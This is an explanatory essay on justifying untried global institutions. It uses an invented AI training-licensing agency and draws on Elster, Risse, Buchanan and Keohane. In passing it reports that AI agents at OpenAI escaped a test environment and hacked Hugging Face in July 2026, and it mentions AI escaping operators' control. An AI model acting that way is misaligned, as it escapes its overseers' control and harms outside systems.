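# Justifying international institutions whose effects cannot be tested in advance

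## What it means to justify an institution nobody has tried

States create international institutions, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Criminal Court, by agreement, and these institutions then issue rules to the states that made them. A government that wants a new institution has to give other governments reasons to join. The most natural reason is that the design has worked before, but some institutions have to cover most of the world before they can do their job, so nobody can see their effects until they are in force. How to justify such an institution is a question for both political philosophers and treaty drafters. It has become a practical question in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments disagree about whether to build a global regulator.

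An invented example makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose that 60 states, among them the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union, found an agency that licenses large training runs. (A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model.) No such agency exists. Call it the licensing agency, and give it these rules:

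- A developer in a member state needs a licence before it starts any training run of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 27 zeros.
- To get the licence, the developer hands over a safety plan and test results from its earlier models, and agrees to stop the run if the agency finds certain dangerous abilities partway through.
- Inspectors may enter any data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts, count the chips and compare the logs with the licences.
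- Members refuse chips and market access to a developer that trains above the line without a licence.
- A council of 15 states sets the threshold by a two-thirds vote. The five states with the most computing power hold permanent seats.

The agency's advocates promise fewer catastrophes in which an AI system escapes its operators' control or helps somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. They also promise a calmer race, since a government that can inspect its rival's data centres has less reason to cut corners. Poorer members, which have no laboratories of their own, would learn what the strongest models can do before those models reach them. These are all forecasts, as is the critics' worry that licences will protect the companies already in the lead.

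### The basic terms

Miklós and Tanyi, in *Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance*, treat an institution as a public system of rules that creates roles with rights and duties. An *institutional order* is a set of connected rules and bodies that shapes how people or states act, and a global order does this for the whole world. The licensing agency is one part of such an order, along with the treaty, the national laws that let a court punish unlicensed training, and the export rules that cut off an offender's supply of chips. An agency without the export rules would need a separate evaluation.

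*Realisation effects* are what a design brings about once it is in force and people have adapted to it. They differ from the design's merits on paper (the licence rule treats every developer alike) and from the difficulties of introducing it (years of negotiation, projects on hold while the agency hires its first inspectors). Most of the argument for the agency depends on one realisation effect, whether dangerous runs have become rarer ten years on, after companies have learned every way round the rules.

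*Endorsing* the agency means judging that states ought to adopt or support it. This is weaker than judging its design to be the best or fully just, so someone who thinks the permanent seats are unfair can still endorse it.

*Legitimacy*, in the normative sense, is the right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this from the sociological sense, in which an institution is legitimate when people widely believe it has that right. For Buchanan and Keohane, having the right means that the institution's officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that the people subject to the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on liking each rule. They give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the rules and so has a reason to follow even a silly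 one. Similarly, if the licensing agency were legitimate, a company that thought the agency was wrong to refuse it a license would still have a reason not to start the run.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this standard below justice. People disagree too much about justice for it to serve as a common test, and even if they agreed, withholding support from every unjust institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. Buchanan and Keohane also offer their standard only "for the time being", since global institutions are new and still changing. Their examples, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, already have a record that critics can examine, while the licensing agency has none.

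### Why nobody can observe the agency's effects beforehand

A global institution has no control group. Researchers can test a medicine by giving it to some patients and not others, and they can at least compare countries with and without a national reform. Once a licensing agency covers the whole world, no countries remain outside it for comparison, and comparing the years before and after can't separate the agency's effects from those of everything else that changed in between.

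Even when a comparable institution exists, it can be a poor guide. *Complexity in Institutional Reform* (Faguet 2025) describes two programmes that moved power to local governments, one in Bolivia and one in Pakistan, which looked alike and began at roughly the same time. In Bolivia the electoral rolls more than doubled, public investment shifted towards basic services, and by 2008 a president at the height of his powers could not reverse the reform. That same year Pakistan's new government shut the local governments down, and nobody complained. Faguet traces the difference to what the leaders privately wanted. Bolivia's ruling party expected to win local elections and so designed a system that worked, while Pakistan's military ruler wanted jobs to hand out and no new rivals. If this is right, the effects of the licensing agency will depend partly on whether its founders want to prevent accidents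 or to keep a competitor behind, and the treaty's wording may reveal which. But scholars worked out the motives in Faguet's cases largely with hindsight, and delegates negotiating the treaty would have to guess.

The benefit also depends on nearly all the major states taking part. If 12 states tried the agency among themselves, a developer that disliked the rules could train its model in a thirteenth, and the 12 would fall behind without making anyone safer. Miklós and Tanyi give the example of population immunity, which needs contributions from a large share of the population even though each person gains by leaving the trouble to others. They add that the result of one party's choice often depends on what many others do, and that those others act on what they expect the first to do. A government that expects its rival to stay outside will keep a secret programme going, but it might drop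 the programme if everybody joined. So the agency could fail among 12 states and still succeed among 60. A successful trial would also prove little, because the volunteers would probably be the states that found the rules easiest to follow.

Companies and governments would also adapt to the rules. Companies would split one run into several that each stay below 10^27 operations, or buy a finished model and improve it with computation that does not count towards the threshold. Governments might declare a favoured laboratory a military site to keep inspectors out. Adaptation can also help the agency. Buchanan and Keohane point out that global institutions sometimes change what states want and give rise to new norms, so unlicensed training might become so disgraceful that no government would risk it. Both kinds of adaptation take years and would not get properly under way in a trial with a known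 end date. A company that expects the rules to lapse in eighteen months can postpone its large run, comply with everything until then, and return to its old plans afterwards.

The harm that the agency is meant to prevent is, with luck, rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a catastrophic accident has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year without the agency and a 1 per cent chance with it. The probability of ten accident-free years would then be about 82 per cent without the agency and 90 per cent with it. An observer who started out 50 per cent confident that the agency works should be about 53 per cent confident after ten accident-free years. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 on this evidence alone would take nearly 300 such years.

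Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes and easier to count. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable break-ins. An agency could show that such incidents became less frequent, but it would still have to guess to what extent fewer break-ins mean fewer catastrophes.

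Finally, AI changes during the test. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a run just under the threshold would produce a model as capable as one that needed eight times as much computation at the start. The trial would then have measured how well the agency controls models that nobody trains any more. If the council kept lowering the threshold to keep up, it would be testing a different rule every year.

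A trial could still show whether an inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the large benefits that would persuade a government to sign are hard to test in advance.

### Risk and ignorance

Uncertainty about outcomes is common and often doesn't prevent a good decision. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many will from its records of many houses. This is a case of *risk*, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Under *ignorance*, there are no agreed probabilities, and sometimes no agreed list of possible outcomes.

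The licensing agency is mostly a case of ignorance. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill the human race by the end of the decade above 10 per cent, The Straits Times reported. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed claims that AI could take over the world. If the agency would reduce the danger by a fifth, then with 8 billion people alive it would save 160 million lives in expectation if the chance is 10 per cent, and 160,000 if it is one in ten thousand, as a sceptic might estimate. These results differ by a factor of a thousand, and the one-fifth reduction is itself an assumption.

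Averaging the estimates, or trusting one's own, may well be a sensible way for one person to settle on a number and decide. It is less useful for justifying the agency to somebody else, because a government that finds 10 per cent absurd has no reason to accept an average that includes it. Some parts of the design are also less uncertain than others. The cost of inspectors is roughly known, and exercises could estimate how often they would catch a hidden data centre. But informed people can honestly hold almost any view about the agency's effect on the race between the United States and China.

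### International AI governance in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no international body licenses AI training, although demand for global oversight grew quickly during the year. On 21 September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks United Nations members to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). On 9 November, Britain and France did join seven other governments and nine companies in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which includes commitments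 on evaluation, accountability and incident reporting but no licensing body. China is pursuing its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The United States opposes any global regulator, a position Trump repeated in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A planned channel for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of development for now and proposes an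 international standards body instead. Apart from Washington's objection to any global regulator, the dispute is the one Buchanan and Keohane describe, in which parties who agree that some institution is needed still have to agree that a particular one deserves their support.

### The steps of a justification

Somebody who has to argue for the licensing agency, or judge the argument, can take the questions in this order.

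1. Decide whether anyone may endorse an untried global order at all. The social theorist Jon Elster and the philosopher Mathias Risse both give reasons for doubt, and if the doubts hold, the argument ends here.
2. Choose the standard that the agency has to meet, including the alternatives against which to compare it.
3. Go through the promises one at a time and sort them by what a trial could show. A trial can check the counting of chips, and probably cannot check the calming of the race.
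4. Run pilots, which are limited trials held before the decision to adopt, on whatever a trial can check.
5. Bring the remainder into force in stages, with conditions fixed beforehand for moving from one stage to the next.
6. Write into the treaty a date on which the rules lapse unless members renew them, or on which members must re-examine them.

The standard comes before the pilots because a trial designed without a standard tends to measure whatever is easiest. For the licensing agency, that would be the number of inspections.

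## Whether an untried global order can be endorsed at all

A person can refuse to endorse the licensing agency without thinking it would do harm, on the grounds that nobody knows enough about the effects of a new global order to say whether states ought to adopt it. This is harder to answer than an ordinary objection, such as that the inspectors would cost too much, because a better design wouldn't remove it. The best arguments of this kind come from debates about economic reform inside countries and about whether the world should have states at all, so applying them to the agency takes some extrapolation.

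### Why trial and error may not help

*The Possibility of Rational Politics*, an essay by Elster from the 1980s, says that a person chooses rationally when she picks the best way to satisfy her desires given her beliefs, her evidence supports those beliefs, and she has collected a sensible amount of evidence. Her rational choice is undetermined if the evidence doesn't settle what to believe. This happens when people don't know the relevant facts or causal connections, or when each person has to predict what the others will do before deciding, since there may be no set of predictions that fit together. A government considering the agency has both problems. It doesn't know how dangerous the next generation of models will be, and it has to guess whether its rival will open its data centres while the rival is guessing about it.

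Elster then argues that a government cannot predict the long-run effects of a large reform from either theory or experience. Social scientists have many partial theories, each of which predicts what a change will do if everything else stays the same. That assumption is fair when the change is small and the period is short. An economist can say with some confidence that if a licence adds 50 million dollars to the cost of a training run, developers will start fewer runs next year. Over ten years, though, chip designers change what they build, defence ministries set up their own laboratories, and each of these changes affects the others. No theory covers all these interactions, so a state that attempts large reforms is, in Elster's phrase, "acting in a fog". An individual can plan a career because most of the things that matter to the plan don't depend on it, but a government that reorganises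 an industry changes the things it would need to hold fixed to predict the result.

The usual response is to give up on prediction and learn by doing. The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which contrasts two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer settles what the ideal society would look like and then rebuilds everything to match. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils and changes one institution at a time to reduce them, watching for mistakes. Popper thought the utopian engineer learns almost nothing from failure. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and a government with such a large project tends to silence the people who would report the damage. The piecemeal engineer can find and repair errors. Popper also thought people agree more easily about evils, such as hunger,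 than about ideals.

Although the licensing agency would cover most of the world, it is close to piecemeal engineering. Popper counted a new tax or a new kind of insurance as piecemeal even when it applied to a whole country, because it leaves the rest of society roughly as it was. The agency would change the rules for only one industry, and it would do so to prevent an evil. But its mistakes would be hard to detect and correct. Because catastrophes are rare, the first ten years would probably look the same whether the agency was working or useless. Even if members found out that it was useless, they might struggle to close it, just as Bolivia's president found it hard to reverse the decentralisation that Faguet describes.

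Elster grants that learning by small steps is a good way to avoid disasters, but he objects that it also blocks reforms that would have succeeded. He calls the method gradient-climbing. A walker in thick fog who always steps uphill, and stops when every step leads down, will reach the top of the nearest hill, but there may be a much higher one across the valley. Elster describes three ways a reformer can take small steps, and he thinks all of them can mislead.

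Introducing a package of reforms one part at a time goes wrong when the parts depend on each other. Suppose a reformer believes that the economy would do better without any monopolies, trade unions or employers' associations, and starts by abolishing them in one sector. The economists Lipsey and Lancaster showed in the 1950s that when several obstacles to efficiency exist, removing one can raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. So a bad result in the first sector is weak evidence against the whole plan. Elster's other example is Eastern Europe, where markets for consumer goods might disappoint without financial markets.

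The licensing agency is a package too. Here is a set of invented figures for its net benefit, depending on which measures are in force:

| Measures in force | Net benefit | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Starting point |
| Inspections only | −1 | They cost money and commercial secrets leak |
| Licences only | −3 | Honest developers wait while dishonest ones train |
| Licences and inspections | −2 | Inspectors catch cheats but nobody punishes them |
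| Licences, inspections and refusal of chips | +10 | Cheating no longer pays |

(Refusing chips to unlicensed developers has no row, because without a licensing system the rule would apply to nobody.) A reformer who adds one measure at a time, and continues only while things improve, stays at zero. But the table shows only that this pattern is possible. Anyone using it to explain away a bad first result needs a separate reason to expect the jump to +10. Otherwise, defenders of any failed policy could claim that it only needed a second measure to succeed.

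A reformer can also try the whole package in a few places. Elster's example is firms that their workers own and run. If a country has only a handful of these, their workers may try harder because they know they are part of an experiment (the Hawthorne effect), or they may be unusually motivated or unusually reckless people. Banks may refuse the firms credit, or sympathisers may bail them out. A cooperative that trains its workers well loses out when they leave for ordinary firms, and this loss would disappear if every firm were a cooperative. But if cooperatives are good at copying new products and bad at inventing them, they will do better as a small minority, with ordinary firms to copy from, than as the only kind of firm.

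All of this could happen to a trial agency with 12 members, and the states most comfortable with the rules would be the ones to volunteer. Developers would behave well while they were being watched. Chipmakers might serve customers in non-member states first, because those orders involve less paperwork. Friendly foundations might lend the agency experts it could never afford for 60 members. The copying problem is probably the most serious. Companies in the 12 states could go on buying strong models from developers elsewhere, so licensing delays would seem to do little harm. Once every developer needed a licence, companies could no longer avoid the delays by buying elsewhere. A 12-state trial could therefore understate the agency's benefits, since dangerous runs would move abroad, and understate its harms as well. Elster gives reasons to expect such errors but doesn't say how large they are,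 which would have to be measured.

Finally, extrapolating from a reform's early results can mislead, because those results may be effects of the transition. Elster points out that institutions change what people want, so a reform should be judged by how the new institutions work with the people they eventually produce. Early results show how they work with people who grew up under the old ones. He cites Tocqueville, who separated the effects of becoming a democracy from the effects of being one. The transition can also look better than what follows. If the old system was good at creating resources and the new one is good at using them, the years just after the switch combine both advantages until the resources run down. Even after the transition, a system that looks wasteful in any given year may grow faster in the long run, a point Elster takes from Tocqueville and Schumpeter.

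The agency might at first benefit from similar inherited conditions. In the first years its inspectors would deal with safety teams that developers had built while competing for customers and staff. If licences later protected the leading companies from competition, those teams might shrink to whatever the application form required. The early results might instead be too pessimistic, since a new agency would have a backlog of applications and inspectors who had never been inside a large data centre.

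Elster concludes that finding the best arrangement by trial and error might take experiments that are both large and long, because small ones are "simply too inconclusive". So the agency's supporters can't point to a successful 12-state trial as proof, and its opponents can't reasonably demand such a trial and then treat failure as decisive. But Elster is asking how a society could find the *best* arrangement. Endorsing the agency requires less, and expecting it to do better than what exists now could be reason enough. Uncertainty about its effects makes this comparison difficult too, but less so, because one agency disturbs fewer things than, say, turning every firm in a country into a cooperative.

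### Justice as a reason to accept the uncertainty

If only a large, long experiment can settle the matter, people have to agree to take part in it, possibly for benefits that arrive decades later or never. Elster thinks that people rarely agree to this for the sake of predicted benefits, but that they will put up with a lot for a reform they consider just. Defenders of a restricted vote predicted that property owners would be harder to bribe, would have time to study politics and would care about the long term, but they still lost. In Elster's account, women won the vote because people came to see their exclusion as degrading, and no party pushed it through to advance women's economic interests. Similarly, the welfare state supports people who were blind from birth, which can't be explained as insurance because nobody can insure against something that has already happened.

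Elster then uses the idea to predict the fate of five economic reforms proposed at the time. One was a Swedish plan for regional funds that would buy company shares, partly with 20 per cent of firms' "excess profits". Another was the economist Martin Weitzman's "share economy", in which workers would bargain for a share of the firm's income instead of a fixed wage, which was supposed to end unemployment. The others were a guaranteed income, a tax system that would spread inherited wealth, and workers' control of firms. Elster thinks only workers' control has a future, because it alone has a simple argument from justice behind it, that hierarchy at work is as arbitrary as hierarchy elsewhere. He sees no future for the share economy because its success is highly uncertain and nobody would feel bound by justice to make it work, though he doesn't claim to show that it would fail.

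The licensing agency does poorly on this test, because its expected benefits, fewer catastrophes and a calmer race, are both predictions. A supporter could instead make a decent argument from justice. A few companies are exposing 8 billion people to a danger that most of them never accepted and cannot move away from. Elster thinks that in a democratic society the defenders of a policy must be able to explain it coherently to the people it affects, and it would be awkward to explain to a farmer in Malawi why he should bear this risk so that a company in California can release its model in spring. But this argument supports some public control of dangerous training, without showing that the threshold should be 10^27 operations or that an international agency is preferable to a set of strict national laws.

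The argument from justice even counts against part of the design, which gives five states permanent seats because they have the most computing power. This resembles the old view that those who pay taxes should have the votes, which Elster describes as treating society like a joint-stock company. A poorer member could ask why its people face the same danger but have less say about it.

Elster's evidence is also selective. Governments have made lasting reforms, such as compulsory vaccination and the rules that keep aircraft apart, because of their predicted benefits. And people's willingness to make sacrifices for a just reform explains how it survives, but doesn't show that they were right to adopt it. If the agency were perfectly fair but drove every dangerous project underground, its fairness would not make up for the harm to the victims of an accident. So an argument from justice can help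 persuade states to accept some uncertainty, and it can rule out some versions of the agency, but somebody still has to compare the likely effects.

### Risse on a world without states

The philosopher Mathias Risse asks whether the world would be better without states, either under a single world government or with no governments at all. He thinks we should neither affirm nor deny that it would. In *Imagine There's No Countries* (2008), a reply to John Lennon's song, he says that we cannot imagine such a world "in any action-guiding way".

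Novelists often describe worlds without countries, but it is hard to give reasons why such a world would turn out as described. We would need to explain, for example, whether the local police would answer to a city, a company or a church, and who would stop a rich region from raising an army. Risse (2013), in *Reply to Abizadeh, Chung and Farrelly*, holds that a vision can't guide action unless its author can show why the world built around it would look this way rather than another. Moving towards the goal gradually doesn't solve the problem, because we would have to understand the goal well enough to know which steps lead towards it.

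Risse supports this with a comparison to history in *On Global Justice*, quoted by Chung (2013) in *Pluralist Internationalism in our Time*. Suppose somebody claims that people would be better off today if states had never existed. To assess this claim, a historian would have to work out what would have happened instead over several centuries, including which empires would have survived, who would have fought whom, and where industry would have begun. Each answer depends on the ones before it, and the historian could not settle any of them from archives. Risse thinks we should therefore suspend judgement on the claim and, for the same reason, on predictions about a future without states.

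Risse still wants to call the state system justified, on two conditions. First, the system has certain moral or prudential advantages, its defenders can answer certain objections, and as far as we understand no alternative has advantages that outweigh these, so we can't conclude that there ought to be no state system. Second, nagging doubts remain, so we can't conclude that there ought to be one either. Risse calls this a moderate sense of "justified", but his practical advice is less moderate. In *A Précis of On Global Justice* (2012), he says that we ought not to abandon states now or aspire to do so eventually.

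The step from the conditions to this advice is the weak point. If we can't tell whether a world without states would be better, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't hope to reach one. Risse's reason seems to be that an aspiration needs a definite object, and "a world without states" covers too many possible worlds, good and bad, to be one. That is a good reason not to start dismantling states, but a weaker reason not to investigate the alternatives, since investigation could make one of them definite enough to judge.

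None of this counts directly against the licensing agency, which would rest on a treaty among states that keep their armies, courts and borders. Risse counts global problem solving through coordination among states as something we can realistically aim for today, and he expects that such efforts may in time change what is realistic. The comparison with history is still useful, because historians make some counterfactual judgements with confidence. They can safely say that more of the *Titanic*'s passengers would have lived if it had carried enough lifeboats, because little else would have had to change that night. We can judge in roughly the same way whether inspectors would find a hidden 100-megawatt data centre. But asking whether the agency would calm the race between the United States and China over twenty years is much closer to asking what Europe would look like if states had never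 formed.

A stronger agency would also come closer to what Risse argues against. If it owned every data centre above 100 megawatts, instead of inspecting them, and had troops to seize any that owners refused to hand over, it would control something that every army and every economy needs. The member states might end up as its provinces, and nobody can say with any confidence what that would be like. Axelsen (2018), in *Against Institutional Conservatism*, notes that Risse rejects even a global organisation with coercive powers whose only task is economic development.

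Risse's two conditions, applied to the agency itself, do not decide between it and the present arrangements. The agency has some likely advantages, its supporters can answer some objections, and as far as anyone understands, nothing else is clearly better. But a defender of the present arrangements could say the same of them, so both could count as justified at once. Buchanan and Keohane, who also compare an institution with its alternatives, require much more.

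### The critics' replies

Chung objects that the ideal of an order can be relevant even if we cannot foresee the order itself. Kant's eighteenth-century essay on perpetual peace had some part in shaping the order that the United Nations represents, and the abbé de Saint-Pierre's peace plan had some part in the history of the European Union. She adds that scholars of international relations who prided themselves on their realism failed to predict the end of the Cold War. When forecasting is this poor, she thinks, ruling out alternatives is as doubtful as embracing them.

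Risse answers that he has no view on whether states should exist forever. He borrows John Rawls's phrase "realistic utopia" for an ideal that people could reach. Whether an ideal qualifies depends on the time, and a world without states might qualify later. He also allows that utopian writing can be useful as beautiful fiction or as a way to draw attention to some feature of our world.

The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. Kant couldn't have predicted the Security Council, and his essay gives no reason to expect that it would work. He made an idea available to people who came later. His case also benefits from hindsight, because for every peace plan with a famous successor there must be many that nobody remembers. Negotiators in a crisis tend to choose among ideas they have already heard of. Chung's reply is therefore a good reason to publish and debate a design for a licensing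 agency even if nobody can yet justify adopting it, but it isn't enough to justify endorsing the design.

Axelsen calls the state system a soft fact, meaning that it exists because people keep upholding it, and they could stop, though only with great effort. Some theorists, Risse among them, treat important soft facts as fixed so that their principles can guide action in the world as it is. Axelsen calls this institutional conservatism and thinks that it defeats its own aims. These theorists accept that we owe poor foreigners at least enough to meet their basic needs. By Axelsen's figures, almost 2.5 billion people live on less than two dollars a day, and he argues that the state system helps to keep them there because governments answer only to their own citizens. Countries make their citizens pay tax, but there is no comparable way to make rich states pay what they owe abroad. So theorists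 who take the state system as given cannot show how to reach a goal they accept. Uncertainty about the alternatives is a reason for caution, but Axelsen wants us to weigh it against the known faults of the present order.

In the case of AI, the soft fact is the race between companies and between governments. Anybody who takes the race as fixed will consider only measures that companies can adopt while racing, such as voluntary promises, and will never consider the agency, which is meant to change how the race works. This seems right as a warning about which options get considered. Axelsen's weighing is less clear for AI than for poverty, though, because poverty can be measured. Some faults of the present AI arrangements are on record, such as the break-ins of July 2026, but the main one is the risk of a catastrophe that informed people consider anything from fairly likely to absurd. Axelsen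 compares a known harm with an unknown alternative, while the agency's supporters have to compare two unknowns. However bad the present is, that doesn't limit how much worse an alternative could be.

Axelsen also discusses the philosopher Aaron James, who defends the state system by arguing that people join a cooperative scheme only if they have some assurance that others will do their part. Nobody has this assurance about a scheme that doesn't exist yet, and Washington and Beijing are more or less in this situation. Axelsen answers with Daniel Weinstock's idea that institutions have to come first and the assurance follows. This is partly right for the licensing agency, because inspections can produce assurance. But a government that signs the treaty and stops its secret projects still lacks that assurance in the months before inspectors start work in its rival's data centres.

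David Wiens (2011) argues in *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments* that people who believe in duties of justice to everyone in the world should, in important cases, want a system of sovereign states, although many of them call for institutions above states. More generally, he denies that we need a picture of fully just institutions before we can recognise an improvement. He proposes "failure analysis", in which reformers find something that existing institutions do badly, work out what causes the failure, and design a change that removes the cause, as an engineer might after a bridge collapse.

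Failure analysis supports the licensing agency only indirectly. In the Hugging Face break-in, the failure presumably lay in how OpenAI had closed off its test environment, and a licence to train wouldn't obviously have prevented it. An analyst who started from this case might recommend standards for sealing off tests, outside checks before dangerous tests begin, and fast reporting of escapes, none of which needs a global licensing body. To justify the agency, the analyst would also have to show that companies neglect such precautions because they are racing, and that no government will slow its own companies while others continue. That may well be true, and researchers can investigate it now, for example by checking whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival releases a strong model.

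The method needs failures to study, but for the worst accidents there are only near misses, which may have different causes from a real catastrophe. It also faces the uncertainty Elster describes, since removing one cause can upset something else. But it requires much less foresight than Risse's question does, because the analyst has to predict only what happens when one cause is removed, rather than describe a whole world.

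### Keeping the present arrangements is untested too

The case for withholding endorsement rests on the assumption that we know the effects of keeping present arrangements. That is reasonable for the state system, which has a record of several centuries. The present arrangements for AI, mostly company policies and national laws, have a record only with the AI systems that have existed so far, and nobody has seen how they cope with systems several times as capable. A government that declines to join the agency is therefore also choosing something untested, the old rules applied to a new technology. Elster wrote about governments that change their institutions, but the effects are just as hard to predict when a government leaves its institutions alone while everything around them changes.

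The parity reply removes a presumption in favour of the present, but it doesn't show that the agency is as good a bet. Both options share the uncertainty about future AI, and the agency adds uncertainty about itself, such as whether its inspectors will be competent and whether one of the permanent members will come to control it. The agency may also be harder to reverse. States that keep the present arrangements can still found it next year, while an agency with a large staff and five powerful patrons might be very hard to close. But waiting keeps the choice open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and the people who most want the agency think something might.

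In *The Constitution of Risk*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule warns, in a point that applies to both sides, that strict precautions against the danger a constitution's drafters fear most, usually tyranny, create risks of their own. Sometimes these include the danger the drafters wanted to avoid. If a constitution restricts the executive too tightly, the government may fail in an emergency, and the public may then turn to a strongman. Vermeule wants drafters to weigh all the risks together instead of minimising one of them.

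The licensing agency is a precaution that creates risks of its own. It could push a government to move its largest training runs to military sites, where no outsider would check them. Its register of large data centres would give an enemy a list of targets in a war. But the rule against endorsing a global order until it is proven to work is also a precaution, and it risks leaving the world without an agency that it turns out to need.

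Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe without the agency, and suppose again that the agency would reduce it by a fifth. Let *q* be the probability that the agency itself causes a disaster of the same size, perhaps a war over an inspection, or a dictatorship that a permanent member builds using the agency's powers. If we ignore the agency's other drawbacks and add the risks, it makes the world safer when *q* is less than 0.2 × *p*. If *p* is 10 per cent, *q* has to be below about 2 per cent. But if *p* is one in ten thousand, *q* has to be below one in fifty thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a new body with the power to cut off a country's chips. So two people can agree about everything in the treaty, including its dangers, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *p*.

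A delegate at the treaty conference can't avoid this problem by suspending judgement, because the present arrangements continue if she abstains. She can honestly say that she expects the agency to do better than the other options, that she can trace the mechanisms by which it would do so, and that she might be wrong. Nothing in Elster or Risse rules out this kind of endorsement, provided that she doesn't base it on a prediction of what the whole world will look like in 2050. She still has to say which options she is comparing the agency with and how much better it needs to be.

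## Choosing a standard of justification: Buchanan and his critics

A delegate who endorses the licensing agency without claiming to foresee the world in 2050 still needs a way to tell a good design from a bad one. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has worked on this kind of problem since the early 1990s, first for secession and later, with the political scientist Robert Keohane, for global institutions. His standards require some knowledge of an institution's effects, but much less than a full forecast would.

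### Judging a principle by what governments would do with it

A region secedes when it leaves a state to form its own. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, describes two main views of when this is permissible. Primary right theories allow some groups to leave unilaterally even if nobody has wronged them. Remedial right theories, including Buchanan's, allow it only if the state has done the group serious harm.

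One popular version of the primary right gives the right to secede to nations. Under it, a region with its own language that votes by 70 per cent to leave a country may do so even if the country has treated it fairly. Buchanan objects to the incentives this would create if international law recognised such a right everywhere, although letting the region go seems respectful. A minority with its own schools, broadcasters and regional parliament might one day take a third of the country with it, so the government would have a reason to close the schools and refuse the parliament while the minority was still weak. A right intended to protect nations would therefore reward governments for stopping them from forming. A remedial right gives governments a much better incentive, because they keep their territory by treating minorities well.

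Buchanan argues that philosophers cannot decide whether nations have a right to secede without considering the institutions that would contain that right, so the problem is not only one for lawyers. In his account, a group that claims the right is claiming that it may create a legitimate state and that others must not interfere, and international law defines what a legitimate state is.

*Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, a paper by a critic of Buchanan, reconstructs how the assessment works. A philosopher identifies the values that existing institutions protect and that deserve protection, such as stability and equality. She then estimates how the new right would affect each of them and compares the total gains and losses, taking into account the other rules that would operate alongside it. The paper criticizes Buchanan for never defining this method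 explicitly, and grants that the estimates will often be conjecture. He does offer more specific tests, including incentive compatibility (the absence of perverse incentives like the one above). Minimal realism, a test from his earlier work, requires that a principle have a significant prospect of eventually becoming law. The philosopher Margaret Moore objects that the rights of slaves and women would once have failed this test.

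Buchanan's method reveals a fault in the licensing agency, which gives permanent seats to the five states with the most computing power. The agency can't work without these states, which is some reason to give them seats. But a government that ranks sixth could win a seat by building data centres faster, and the governments just above it would build more to keep theirs. If the treaty fixes the five when states sign, this competition for seats will end then. If it updates the ranking every few years, the agency will keep rewarding the race it is supposed to calm.

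The critic's paper argues that perverse incentives don't count against a right, because they come from the people who react badly to it. Even if campaigns for gay rights provoke conservatives into passing hostile laws, it doesn't follow that gay people lack those rights. The paper recommends instead designing the institution to discourage the bad reaction. The objection is good when a right exists independently of the law. It has less force for the agency's seats, because nobody has a prior moral claim to one and the only reason for the rule is what it achieves. The advice about design is still useful, because the delegate can ask for a different way of filling the seats without giving up on the agency.

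Arguments from incentives are forecasts too. They concern the direction in which a rule pushes people, though not how far they will move, and Elster's interacting changes could outweigh the effect. But a delegate needs to know little else about the world to work out that the sixth-ranked government would want a seat.

### The Complex Standard

In his 2004 book on international law, *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, Buchanan made legitimacy depend on a minimum of justice. As Choe explains in *Just International Normative Structure* (2012), an institution could legitimately exercise political power only if it protected the most basic human rights and did so by means that respected them. Choe thinks this standard would disqualify too many existing institutions.

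Buchanan's later account, developed with Keohane, requires less than justice, so governments that prefer different AI regulators can still support the same one for moral reasons. Buchanan and Keohane think support given for moral reasons may also be more stable than support from self-interest. For example, a country whose companies suddenly pulled ahead might have no selfish reason left to stay in the licensing agency.

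Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to give an institution, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is worth more, but weak democracies join the WTO largely because they have little choice. Voters are also many steps removed from international officials, and the rules affect people who live outside those democracies. Global democracy would need a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

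The *Complex Standard* instead combines several elements. The first is the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Without it, there is a strong presumption that the institution is illegitimate, though no single democracy has a veto. Periodically reaffirming the treaty would be one way to keep the consent current. On this account, China's membership adds nothing to the licensing agency's legitimacy, but the agency could hardly calm the race without it. A small democracy's consent does count, although if its developers need chips from member states, it will join under much the same pressure that weak states face in the WTO.

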